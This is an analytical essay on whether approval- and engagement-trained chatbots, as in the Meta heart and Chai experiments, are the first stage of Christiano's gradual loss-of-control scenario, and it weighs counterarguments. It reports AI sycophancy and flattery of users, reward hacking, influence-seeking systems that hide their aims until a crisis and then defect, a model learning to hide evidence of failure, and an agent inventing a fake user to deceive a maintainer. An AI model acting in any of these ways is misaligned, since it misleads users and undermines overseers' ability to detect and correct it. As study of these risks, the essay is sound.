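# Engagement-optimized chatbots as evidence for a gradual loss of human control

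## The gradual scenario and the chatbots compared with it

Engagement-optimized chatbots are conversational AI systems that companies train, or choose for release, partly based on signs that users like the answers and come back. Engagement means how often and how long people use a product, and one measure of it is the share of users who return each day. Companies rely on such measures because returning users are easier to count than users whose lives improved.

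That habit is much older than AI. Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that machine learning could turn it into a slow catastrophe in which human intentions stop steering society. The post came out more than three years before ChatGPT and doesn't discuss chatbots. Later readers made the comparison, and some of them see chatbots that please and retain their users as the first stage of what Christiano described. Others think the chatbots are an ordinary product failure, or that the real danger is AI systems that plan.

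### Christiano's two stories

Christiano offered two stories as alternatives to the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Both assume that people fail at intent alignment, the task of building AI systems that try to do what their creators want. Both also fit a world where AI improves gradually enough to spread through the economy before anything goes wrong.

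Part I begins with trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or build a model of Bob and search it for the action that wins his vote. Either way, they soon get a clear result. But if they want to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he would like, they can't quickly tell a good attempt from a bad one. They have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

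Christiano gives five pairs of this kind, with the easily measured goal first:

- persuading someone, against helping them find out what is true;
- making a person feel less uncertain, against adding to what they know about the world;
- raising the life satisfaction that people report, against helping them live well;
- lowering the number of reported crimes, against preventing crime;
- increasing someone's wealth on paper, against increasing their actual control over resources.

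The first three can happen in a conversation, which is why the comparison with chatbots arises at all. The other two require a police force and a financial system.

In each pair, the easy goal can serve as a proxy for the hard one. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they value but can't readily measure. Proxies often work well, and reported crime, for example, usually falls when crime falls. They become less reliable when people try hard to change the number, because there tend to be easier ways to change it than the intended one. A police force can lower reported crime by making crimes tedious to report.

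Machine learning enters at the second step. Companies and governments chased easy numbers long before it existed, but its methods make the problem worse. Most machine learning either tries many things and repeats what worked, or predicts what will work and does that, and both approaches need a score. The technique therefore greatly strengthens the pursuit of goals that have a score and helps much less with goals that have none, so human deliberation about the future slowly loses ground to optimization. This argument is about current methods, and the scenario would be much less convincing if future AI systems turned out to be equally good at pursuing goals that nobody can measure.

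Then the proxies stop tracking what they stand for. A corporation pursuing profit mostly delivers things customers want, as long as that is the best way to earn money. In the scenario, stronger optimization leads to other ways of making money, including manipulating customers, capturing regulators and eventually extortion and theft. UC Berkeley CHAI (2025), a university center for AI safety research, used this passage in a slide deck under the heading that profit is a misaligned objective. Public statistics could also become misleading. Ben Pace, in a summary of the post and its discussion, described a country in which GDP, life satisfaction and the approval ratings of Congress all rise while the underlying reality gets worse, and people can't find this out because they depend on the same systems for their information.

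For a while, people cope by fixing measures that have gone bad and forbidding the worst abuses. The scenario depends on this stage ending. It ends first because the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to machine learning as well. That requires a score for a successful repair, which is one more proxy. For example, a city might check its crime software against a survey of residents, then automate the checking with software that learns what changes the survey results. Later, attempts at large-scale reform run into millions of systems already in place, each tuned to its own simple goal. Even without coordinating, these systems will each tend to work around a reform that would lower all their scores. A state that does sharply slow its use of these systems falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

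Christiano calls this gradual loss of control "going out with a whimper." It has no clear turning point. People really do get richer for a while, educated people sincerely disagree about whether things are going well, and the forces taking over look much like corporate lobbying. Pace compares giving up the technology at that stage to living like the Amish, only more extreme.

The gradual scenario is thin as a forecast because it has no dates or probabilities and is vague about which systems would resist repair and how. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues set out a related thesis, called gradual disempowerment, which emphasizes AI replacing people's participation in the economy, culture and state.

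Part II describes AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors, and some of these may amount to seeking influence. A system that behaved this way would do well in training, because good scores are how a system gets deployed and trusted. It would make itself useful and look harmless until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, made recovery impossible for humans. Then the automated systems would fail or defect in a cascade. Pace labels Part I "failure by loss of control" and Part II "failure by enemy action". In Part I the systems are trying to do their jobs very well, while in Part II they act against people to take control. Several commenters disliked the word "enemy" because it sounded to them like human misuse of AI. The two scenarios can overlap, because influence-seeking systems could take hold in the world of Part I and tip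 it into Part II. Christiano later described power-seeking as the main way the gradual failure becomes permanent.

### How companies train chatbots on approval

A chatbot begins as a base model trained on a large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then turns a base model into ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well and fewer like those that scored badly. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules of behavior, and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished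 chatbot behaves.

People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use human ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer. In the usual version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the raters are annotators who follow written guidelines. Ordinary users can also supply ratings by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart, and both kinds of rating are approval signals.

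User approval can influence a model again just before release. OpenAI puts each new model through stored test questions, safety checks and hands-on sessions with experienced staff, then runs an A/B test, a live trial in which a small number of users get the new version. The company looks at their thumbs up and down, which of two answers they prefer, and how much they use the product. A company could therefore leave thumbs ratings out of training and still select for models that get more thumbs up.

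Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta show the whole process with numbers in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They were concerned that trained annotators may not want what everyday users want, so they looked for a signal from real users of the Meta AI chatbot. They chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that a user can attach to a message, partly for commercial reasons. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

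Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict them, and the model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the live rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They then trained three versions with different weights on predicted hearts: 0, 0.1 (moderate) and 0.3 (aggressive). All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the aggressive one by 28%, though the latter is a tiny absolute gain, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores slipped in both.

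The aggressive version also began saying goodbye for no reason, in one case turn after turn to somebody typing gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to earn one. "Bye" went from 0.72% of responses in the baseline to 2.8%, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The team had chosen hearts partly for their link with retention, but a chatbot that keeps ending the conversation seems unlikely to retain users. This is a small case of overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for falls.

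Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional characters, and it aimed directly to increase engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) define two main measures. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session. Retention on day X is the share of users who talk to the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. They say retention is the figure commercial operators usually want to raise, but measuring it at thirty days takes thirty days, so for training they used signals available immediately. In the simplest version, a response counted as engaging if the user sent any reply.

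A reward model learned to predict that label. The Chai team had the unchanged chatbot draft several responses each time and showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30% in a test on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The team used a reply as a proxy for retention, and retention as a proxy for the user's enjoyment, on the assumption that captivated people talk longer and come back. The measures did not cover whether the longer conversations did anyone any good, though that may be a reasonable omission for an entertainment product.

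Companies differ considerably in how openly they pursue such figures. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but it does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is probably often true, but return rates alone can't distinguish usefulness from habit.

### Sycophancy

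Sycophancy is the fault that people most often attribute to training on approval. A sycophantic model tends to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Researchers define the term differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea from Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as doing whatever makes people happy in the short term, to Perez and colleagues, who observed in 2022 that language models repeat back the answers a user prefers. The popular definition now comes from Sharma and colleagues, who describe sycophancy as giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

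That definition suits experiments, because a tester can compare an answer with a known fact, but it works badly in other cases. A chatbot can warmly praise a weak business plan without saying anything false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore does not require a factual error. It counts affirmation as sycophantic when it replaces independent judgment or a correction the user needed, which can include proceeding as if a doubtful premise were true. Warmth, politeness, suitable empathy and genuine agreement do not count by themselves.

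By this standard, the Meta experiment shows less than it may seem to. The most visible change in the heart-trained versions was a bubblier tone with more exclamation marks, and a cheerful chatbot can still tell people they are wrong. Hearts did increase most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where comfort is hard to separate from agreement. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimized for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of labels that reward affirmation, because a model trained on them learns to equate supporting people with endorsing their beliefs. At its worst, sycophancy goes well beyond flattery to fueling anger and impulsive actions, both of which OpenAI listed when it explained why it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

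### Five links between a metric and a loss of control

A chatbot that flatters its users is some evidence for the start of Christiano's scenario but very little evidence about its end. The scenario can be divided into five steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. *People or machines optimize a proxy.* The Meta and Chai experiments are plain instances, with the proxy named and the size of the push on record.

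2. *The proxy parts from what people value.* The needless goodbyes are a harmless example. A serious one would be a chatbot that users rate more highly as it serves them worse.

3. *People's own feedback fails to correct it.* If users disliked what harmed them, their ratings would pull the chatbot back into line. At Meta the hearts did nothing of the kind. The warning came from annotators' standards of helpfulness and from researchers who read the transcripts.

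4. *Something resists the repairs or locks them out.* Lock-in is the point after which nobody can correct a bad course any longer. The Meta team met no such obstacle. They compared a few weights and judged that the moderate version struck a healthy balance.

5. *Society as a whole loses the ability to steer.* This is a claim about institutions, and a count of harmed users can't establish it. A country can contain a great many people with bad chatbot habits and still pass a law about chatbots.

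The chance of the whole scenario is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where p₁ is the chance that the first link holds, p₂ the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. Evidence from chatbots might bring p₁ and p₂ close to 1. But if p₄ were one in a hundred (a number chosen only for illustration), the product would stay below one in a hundred, however strong the evidence about flattery. The links may share causes, though. If users' ratings turn out to be a poor check on a simple product, that is a reason to raise the estimated chance that human judgment will be a poor check on more complicated systems. Much of the disagreement is about how far to raise it.

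### Three differences from the scenario

Someone who doubts the comparison can point to three disanalogies between today's chatbots and the scenario.

People choose the metrics. A team at Meta chose the heart and its weight, and could have chosen something else. In the later stages of the scenario, human intentions no longer decide what society pursues, but here the intentions of identifiable employees decide it quite directly, and they or their employer can be blamed if the result is bad. The counterargument is that people also construct the proxies in Part I. The distinction would then depend on how free the choice is, and whether a company could drop an engagement figure that its competitors kept.

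The chatbots' harms are visible and reversible. Anyone who reads a few transcripts can spot a chatbot that replies to gibberish with a goodbye, and a company that dislikes its new model can restore the old one. In Christiano's scenario, there is no agreed moment when things went wrong, and by the end the damage can't be reversed. But his scenario also includes an early period in which people notice failures and fix them. A successful rollback is therefore to be expected whether or not the scenario is right, so it is weak evidence either way. Harms that stayed hidden for years, or that a company saw but had too much at stake to undo, would be more informative.

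No agent plans the outcome. Training only made the heart-trained chatbot more likely to produce certain phrases. For people who think the danger lies in AI systems that plan, this removes what could make a failure permanent, because a system with no aims of its own has no reason to resist repair. Part I doesn't obviously need a scheming AI either, because its systems are only doing their jobs, but they may be far more capable than this kind of chatbot. According to a comment under Pace's summary, the AI systems in Part I are neither "narrow" nor "non-agentic". That would make them more like an automated company that pursues profit for years and adjusts its methods when someone gets in the way.

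## The case that chatbots show the scenario's first stage

People who see chatbots as the opening of Christiano's scenario don't have to show that chatbots are already doing enormous harm. Their case is about what produces the harm, and it comes down to four premises:

1. Approval signals and return visits are proxies for how well a chatbot serves its users.
2. Companies optimize chatbots for these proxies.
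3. The result displaces what users would endorse on reflection. People get more of the answers they like on the spot and fewer of the answers they would want after thinking it over.
4. The same forces will act on more capable systems with wider roles.

*Position* argues that the first three hold for chatbots that give personal advice, and its explanation starts with the timing of feedback. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job can click thumbs-up within seconds but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. By then the company can't easily tell which conversation helped, or whether any did. Training needs a large supply of scores, so it relies on the ones users give right away. Usage-based pricing and retention targets add to the problem by rewarding more conversation even when the user would be better off with less.

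Delay alone would only make approval a noisy measure. Approval displaces what people would endorse on reflection only if its errors lean in one direction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to expect this on platforms that rank content: clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions, so an algorithm trained on them learns what people react to. Ratings of advice plausibly lean the same way, since agreement is pleasant immediately, and in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgment. But nobody can directly observe what a person would endorse on reflection, and some people have surely thought about it and still want encouragement.

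Outsiders can't easily establish how hard companies optimize for return visits. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing ads in ChatGPT. She then published a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, Hitzig says that OpenAI reportedly already optimizes for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. She relies on published reports for this claim, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds coming from a former insider. The premise doesn't depend on OpenAI, though, because Meta and Chai have both described training on hearts and replies.

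### The precedent of recommender systems

The argument predates the chatbots. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied it to recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for a social media feed. He argued that software designed to get clicks can show people what they already like, but can also change people to make them more predictable. Because people with extreme political views click more predictably, the software learns to push its users toward extremes. Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

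A hypothetical example shows how changing a person's views could increase clicks. Suppose a feed shows 100 items to someone with moderate views, who clicks on half of them, for a total of 50 clicks. Now suppose the feed starts with 20 angrier items. The person clicks on only 30% of these, but they harden the person's views so much that he or she clicks on 80% of the remaining 80 items. The total is then 6 + 64 = 70 clicks, even though each angrier item was less likely to be clicked than a regular one.

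Russell's mechanism therefore needs software that gets credit for later clicks. Software that picks the item most likely to earn a click right now would not choose angry items for their later effect on users, although it might still change people by accident. Facebook has at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning, a method that can take later rewards into account, for its notifications, but this doesn't show that the software changed anyone's politics. Changing people is hard, and a feed might gain few clicks that way compared with those it gets by matching the tastes people already have. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) point to increasing evidence that what people see shapes what they prefer. This supports the claim that feeds change their users, but doesn't show that the software learned to exploit the effect.

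The same distinction applies to chatbots. Training on a thumbs-up for a single answer does not reward later effects on the user. But anything that leaves users more attached will raise the share who return the next week, including changes in the users themselves. So a company that chooses between versions by how many people come back is closer to Russell's case than one that trains only on ratings of single answers.

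In a 2019 comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked whether the scenario described a future catastrophe or just current events. He thought the problems in Part I had been quite bad before machine learning existed and that machine learning was making them much worse. In his view, civilization had little ability left to get anything that a short-term feedback loop couldn't measure.

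This is the plainest statement that the scenario has already begun, and it came before ChatGPT. That makes it awkward to call chatbots the *first* stage, since on this account they joined a process that was well under way. Critics could also reply that people have long chased bad metrics and can still pass laws and vote governments out. Mowshowitz would presumably say that people have lost more of that ability than they think.

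Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts part of the precedent. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI. He says they clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but keep people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term ones.

### Why a chatbot may be a closer match than a feed

A feed chooses among things that already exist, while a chatbot writes something new for one person. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) describes this as selecting information versus reflecting and elaborating the user's own way of seeing things. Someone who suspects that their coworkers are plotting against them is unlikely to find a video about those coworkers, but a chatbot can help them work out the suspected plot in detail. Optimization therefore has a much wider range of options, which includes anything that someone could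 put into words.

Chatbots are also closer than feeds to Christiano's scenario in the type of score they learn from. Feeds mostly learn from behavior such as clicks, but many chatbots learn from people's judgments of whether an answer was good, and such judgments are central to Christiano's picture of Part I. In the discussion under his post, he imagined systems that take whatever actions are predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He expected the videos to keep looking fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problems would involve facts too complicated for the people watching to understand. A chatbot that earns a thumbs-up for bad advice is a much simpler case, but the person rating it also can't see what is wrong.

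MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) also reports that the context a model accumulates over long conversations can lead it to mirror its user's viewpoints. Personalizing each chatbot further may not help. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) treats the echo chambers of recommender systems as the closest analogy to lock-in through language models, and argues that personalization only shrinks the echo chamber from one shared by everybody to one for each user.

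People also ask chatbots for personal advice, which they don't ask of a feed, and the answers tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. People may also be less guarded with a chatbot than with a feed. Hitzig writes that users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they believed they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. Suspicion is only a partial defense in the mathematical model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), where users who know that a chatbot may be flattering them can still spiral into false beliefs.

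In some ways feeds still match the scenario better. They influence what millions of people see and argue about in public, while most chatbot flattery stays in private conversations. A user can also tell a chatbot to argue against them, which few feeds allow.

### More users, wider roles and more capable systems

The people who hold the fourth premise, that the same forces will act on later systems, have different things in mind.

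Altman is thinking about the number of users, because a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when it affects hundreds of millions of people.

In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that social media does harm through its effect on communication, while AI will also influence how people design products, write laws and diagnose diseases. This would give companies opportunities to control more of society. Schneier fears that governments will fail to regulate AI as they failed to regulate social media. Fortune (2026) reports that juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against Meta over harms to children only after more than a decade of warnings from parents and child advocates.

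A third version of the argument is about capability and comes closest to Christiano's. Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell a good business plan from one that merely sounds good, so may hire a sycophant who ruins the company. Similarly, an AI financial adviser that earns approval by making its customers money might put their money into complex Ponzi schemes because the returns look great. People would notice some of these failures afterwards and penalize the model for them. Cotra thinks it very unclear whether this would make the model honest or teach it to hide the evidence, and with a capable enough model nobody may be able to tell which.

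Christiano's recent view of the available repairs is similar. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing what the designers wanted) to help up to the next few generations of models. He doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

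*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a lecture in Toronto where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related point. He said that getting a system to produce answers people like doesn't ensure that it is pursuing the goals people intended. But Christiano's example at the same event was an AI agent that posted malicious code and then invented a supportive user to win over the software's maintainer. That agent was deceiving people who stood in the way of its task, which is quite different from flattering a customer.

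None of these writers combines the four premises to conclude that flattering chatbots are the first stage of a loss of human control. *Position* accepts three of them but recommends that companies offer an opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being, which assumes that companies are still free to choose. Schneier considers sycophancy a corporate decision that the technology doesn't require. Hitzig's two main fears are a free product that manipulates its users and an expensive one that benefits only a few. Mowshowitz did say in 2019 that the scenario was under way, but he was talking about other systems. The full claim is an inference from these sources, and someone could agree with all of them and still reject it.

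### What "early sign" can mean

Chatbots might show, at small scale, the same mechanism that would drive a gradual loss of human control. When a model bridge shakes in a wind tunnel, engineers learn something about the real bridge, even though the model will never cause it to fall. The test is informative because the same forces act on both, and it stops being informative if the builders change the real bridge's design.

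Chatbots might instead be a step on the causal path to a loss of control, but only if they change something that the later steps depend on. The obvious candidate is their users, whose judgment is supposed to constrain chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports roughly this kind of change, since people who come to find other people tiring may want more flattery from machines. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes language models and their users as influencing each other, which would let such a change affect later models.

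Or chatbots may merely resemble the scenario's first stage, which makes the scenario easier to imagine but does very little to make it more likely. Tabloids are also optimized for a metric and can leave their readers worse informed, but it would be odd to call them the first stage of an AI catastrophe.

The claim that approval and return visits are proxies only requires chatbots to resemble the scenario. Tabloid sales figures are proxies in the same way, so we learn almost nothing about AI from this claim alone. The claim that companies optimize for these proxies has to involve the same mechanism as the scenario, which is a machine search for whatever raises the score rather than an editor's hunch about headlines.

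The claim about displacement also needs the shared mechanism, and it further requires that the optimization cause the decline. If chatbots flatter people mainly because they learned from a lot of polite writing, the flattery isn't an example of the problem Christiano describes. A good test is whether optimizing harder for the proxy makes the answers worse, as it seemed to when Meta raised the weight on hearts.

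The fourth premise requires a small-scale mechanism, but it also requires that companies train later systems on similar scores and that their repairs fail to keep up. This is enough to call chatbots a warning. Calling them the first *stage* implies that they help cause the later loss of control, so the argument must also show how changes in individuals weaken institutions. Good evidence would be raters who have grown so used to flattery that they no longer mark it down, or lawmakers who accept a chatbot's reassurances about a bill to regulate chatbots.

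## The case that this is an ordinary product failure

Someone can accept most of the argument that chatbots are the first stage of a gradual loss of human control and still reject its conclusion. On this view, flattery is a fault in a new product, and people will find and fix such faults as they usually have. Early cars, for example, were dangerous, and a century of standards and lawsuits made them much safer.

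### Dantzig's diet

The LessWrong user grue_slinky made an early version of this case in late 2019, in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. The post raises three objections to the gradual scenario, though grue_slinky doesn't claim that any of them is decisive.

One argument for this view is historical. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best mix of quantities within a set of limits. It solved a large class of problems that had been impractical to solve, and Dantzig tried it on his own meals. He gathered data on foods, set up the problem carefully, and told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer prescribed, starting that night. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds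 he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

grue_slinky thinks people usually treat new methods this way. They try a method on everything, find out where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there, and the trying-out rarely does much harm. Someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget about love, honor and justice, which nobody can reduce to arithmetic. In fact people mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, and went on valuing the rest.

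Meta's experiment with hearts fits this pattern quite well, since the team saw the needless goodbyes and preferred a milder setting. But Dantzig could check his program's diet before eating any of it, whereas a company learns what its chatbot does partly by releasing it, so some users get bad advice before anyone knows it is bad. Flattery is also harder to recognize as a mistake than 500 gallons of vinegar, because people tend to like it.

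grue_slinky also saw no sign that the scenario was under way. Companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning, and a gradual process should become visible gradually. Flattering chatbots came later and could be the missing evidence. But grue_slinky also asked how capable AI has to be before the trouble becomes noticeable, and that question still has no good answer. If the scenario only starts once AI runs most of the economy, then the quiet 2010s don't count against it. For the same reason, today's chatbots would count very little in its favor.

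The remaining objection is that Christiano has no special reason to single out the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Deep learning had other weaknesses at the time. It needed huge datasets, so it might have helped microeconomics much more than macroeconomics, where a country's GDP supplies a few hundred data points at most. It was also poor at learning what causes what. Someone could base a story of doom on either weakness.

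This objection has held up less well than the other two. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This gap is close to Christiano's distinction, and two of the three writers are prominent critics of the idea that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe.

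### Using AI to undo the damage

Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, argued in the discussion under Christiano's post that society wouldn't spend long in a state where manipulative systems slowly wear down human control. If people have fairly aligned AI, he wrote, they will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and will largely reverse problems like the manipulation that results from maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they have already lost the power to reverse such problems, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

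This is only partly reassuring, because Shulman was not optimistic in that discussion. He complained that Christiano's wording obscured that AI systems would end up controlling the military. But today's chatbots are clearly on the reversible side of his distinction. A company could have one model read a million conversations and mark the ones where another model flattered its user, then train that second model to stop. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote under the same post that he somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because more capable AI should also improve human reasoning.

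Another commenter objected that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to improve alignment, so Shulman's plan is most plausible if people can check the system's solutions. But if they can, supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. The flattery detector has the same problem. If its makers trained it on human ratings, it may miss the flattery that the raters missed.

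The plan also works only if someone wants the reversal. Facebook is an awkward example because years of warnings preceded the verdicts against Meta.

Donald Hobson, another commenter, described what ordinary patching might look like. A system that controls a city's traffic lights might make people drive in circles, because cars that keep moving don't count as part of a jam. Hobson expected such failures to make people more cautious about using these systems, and thought the remaining mismatch in goals would be no worse than under modern capitalism. He also said that a system trained to lower reported crime would need many rounds of patches before it found a trick that humans didn't notice. He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes how people could unintentionally train a system to cheat in ways they don't notice.

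### AI as a normal technology

The most developed version of the ordinary view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay about AI in general by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the changes could still be enormous. They expect these changes to take decades, because organizations have to rearrange their work around a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

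Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a misaligned AI system would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it runs red lights or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and would never give it a more important job. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology, and they think the market mostly reinforces it. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo had a strong safety culture and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

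Applied to chatbots, the argument is that flattery is a failure in a junior role, where failures do limited damage and people learn from them. But whoever decides on the promotion may not see flattery as a failure. Unlike the robot, which breaks the law in plain view, a flattering assistant could get excellent reviews from the people it works for and get the bigger job because of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently from cars. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Tracing a social harm to a feed is extremely hard, and the research is still contested. TikTok also pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. A chatbot that gives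 personal advice seems closer to social media, because its effects are also slow and hard to trace. So someone can believe that AI is a normal technology and still expect flattery to go uncorrected for a long time.

They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that tests of AI persuasion often ask for only a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. If they are right, chatbots probably can't persuade whole populations to do themselves serious harm. But a chatbot that flatters people doesn't have to persuade them, because it mostly tells them what they already want to hear.

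Their 2026 restatements keep the framework and clarify its conditions. In a May essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan separate their argument about jobs, which relies on slow adoption, from their argument about misuse, which can't rely on it because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change. Similarly, slow adoption gives chatbot users little protection, because a company can change how its chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people overnight. The ordinary view therefore has to rely on companies' failures being repaired.

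In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement (AI automating AI research). In November, Kapoor and colleagues said that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. That is a major condition, because the gradual scenario is mostly about institutions that stop serving their purpose.

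### What human choice and reversible harm are meant to show

People choose a chatbot's metrics, which is meant to show that they can fix a bad metric simply by choosing a better one. OpenAI's staff decided to launch the flattering update to GPT-4o, and the company then decided to withdraw it. The metric may have diverged from what people value, but people can still replace it.

People who see this as an ordinary product failure argue that mistakes don't accumulate, because the harms are visible and reversible. If people undo each of a thousand mistakes within a week, society ends up roughly where it began. One mistake that stays hidden for twenty years could do more damage, because a great deal may depend on it by then. The ordinary view can therefore hold even if companies keep releasing badly behaved chatbots, as long as people find and repair them as fast as companies release them.

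The two points support each other less than they seem to. Being free to change a metric only helps if the people with that freedom want to change it, and a company that has chosen a profitable metric can also choose not to look very hard for harm.

### How much a quick repair tells us

Early repairs also succeed in Christiano's scenario. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said the breakdown comes much later, after people have made a collective system far more powerful than humans. Humans eventually can't roll the changes back because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world don't want them to. The quotation marks are his, and he seems to have meant AI systems. No chatbot company is anywhere near that point, so both sides should have expected companies to withdraw flattering models.

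Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how little such an event should change anyone's mind. Let G mean that the gradual scenario is broadly right, and R that a company quickly repairs a flattering chatbot. Then:

P(G | R) = P(R | G) × P(G) / [P(R | G) × P(G) + P(R | not G) × P(not G)]

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone gives the scenario a 20% probability. They think a quick repair has a 0.9 chance of happening if the scenario is right and a 0.8 chance if it is wrong, because companies leave many ordinary faults alone for years. Seeing a quick repair would then raise the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22%. Swapping the two likelihoods would lower it to about 18%. Either way, the repair changes the probability by only about two percentage points.

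Now suppose that people watch the industry for several years and find that companies fix flattering models more slowly or less thoroughly when their rivals are gaining users. If this has a 0.6 chance of happening under the gradual scenario and a 0.2 chance otherwise, the probability of that scenario rises from 20% to about 43%. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 3 here but only 1.125 for the quick repair.

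| Observation (starting from 20%) | Chance if the scenario is right | Chance if it is wrong | Probability of the scenario afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company quickly repairs a flattering chatbot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Repairs weaken as competition grows | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
| Repairs hold up as competition grows | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Repairs weaken, but ordinary products often go this way | 0.6 | 0.4 | 27% |

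Repairs might hold up, so the test could count against the gradual scenario. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize, called their reply to critics *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The gradual scenario would deserve that label if its supporters counted both successful and failed repairs in its favor. Anyone who would raise their estimate to 43% on seeing repairs weaken has to lower it to 11% on seeing them hold.

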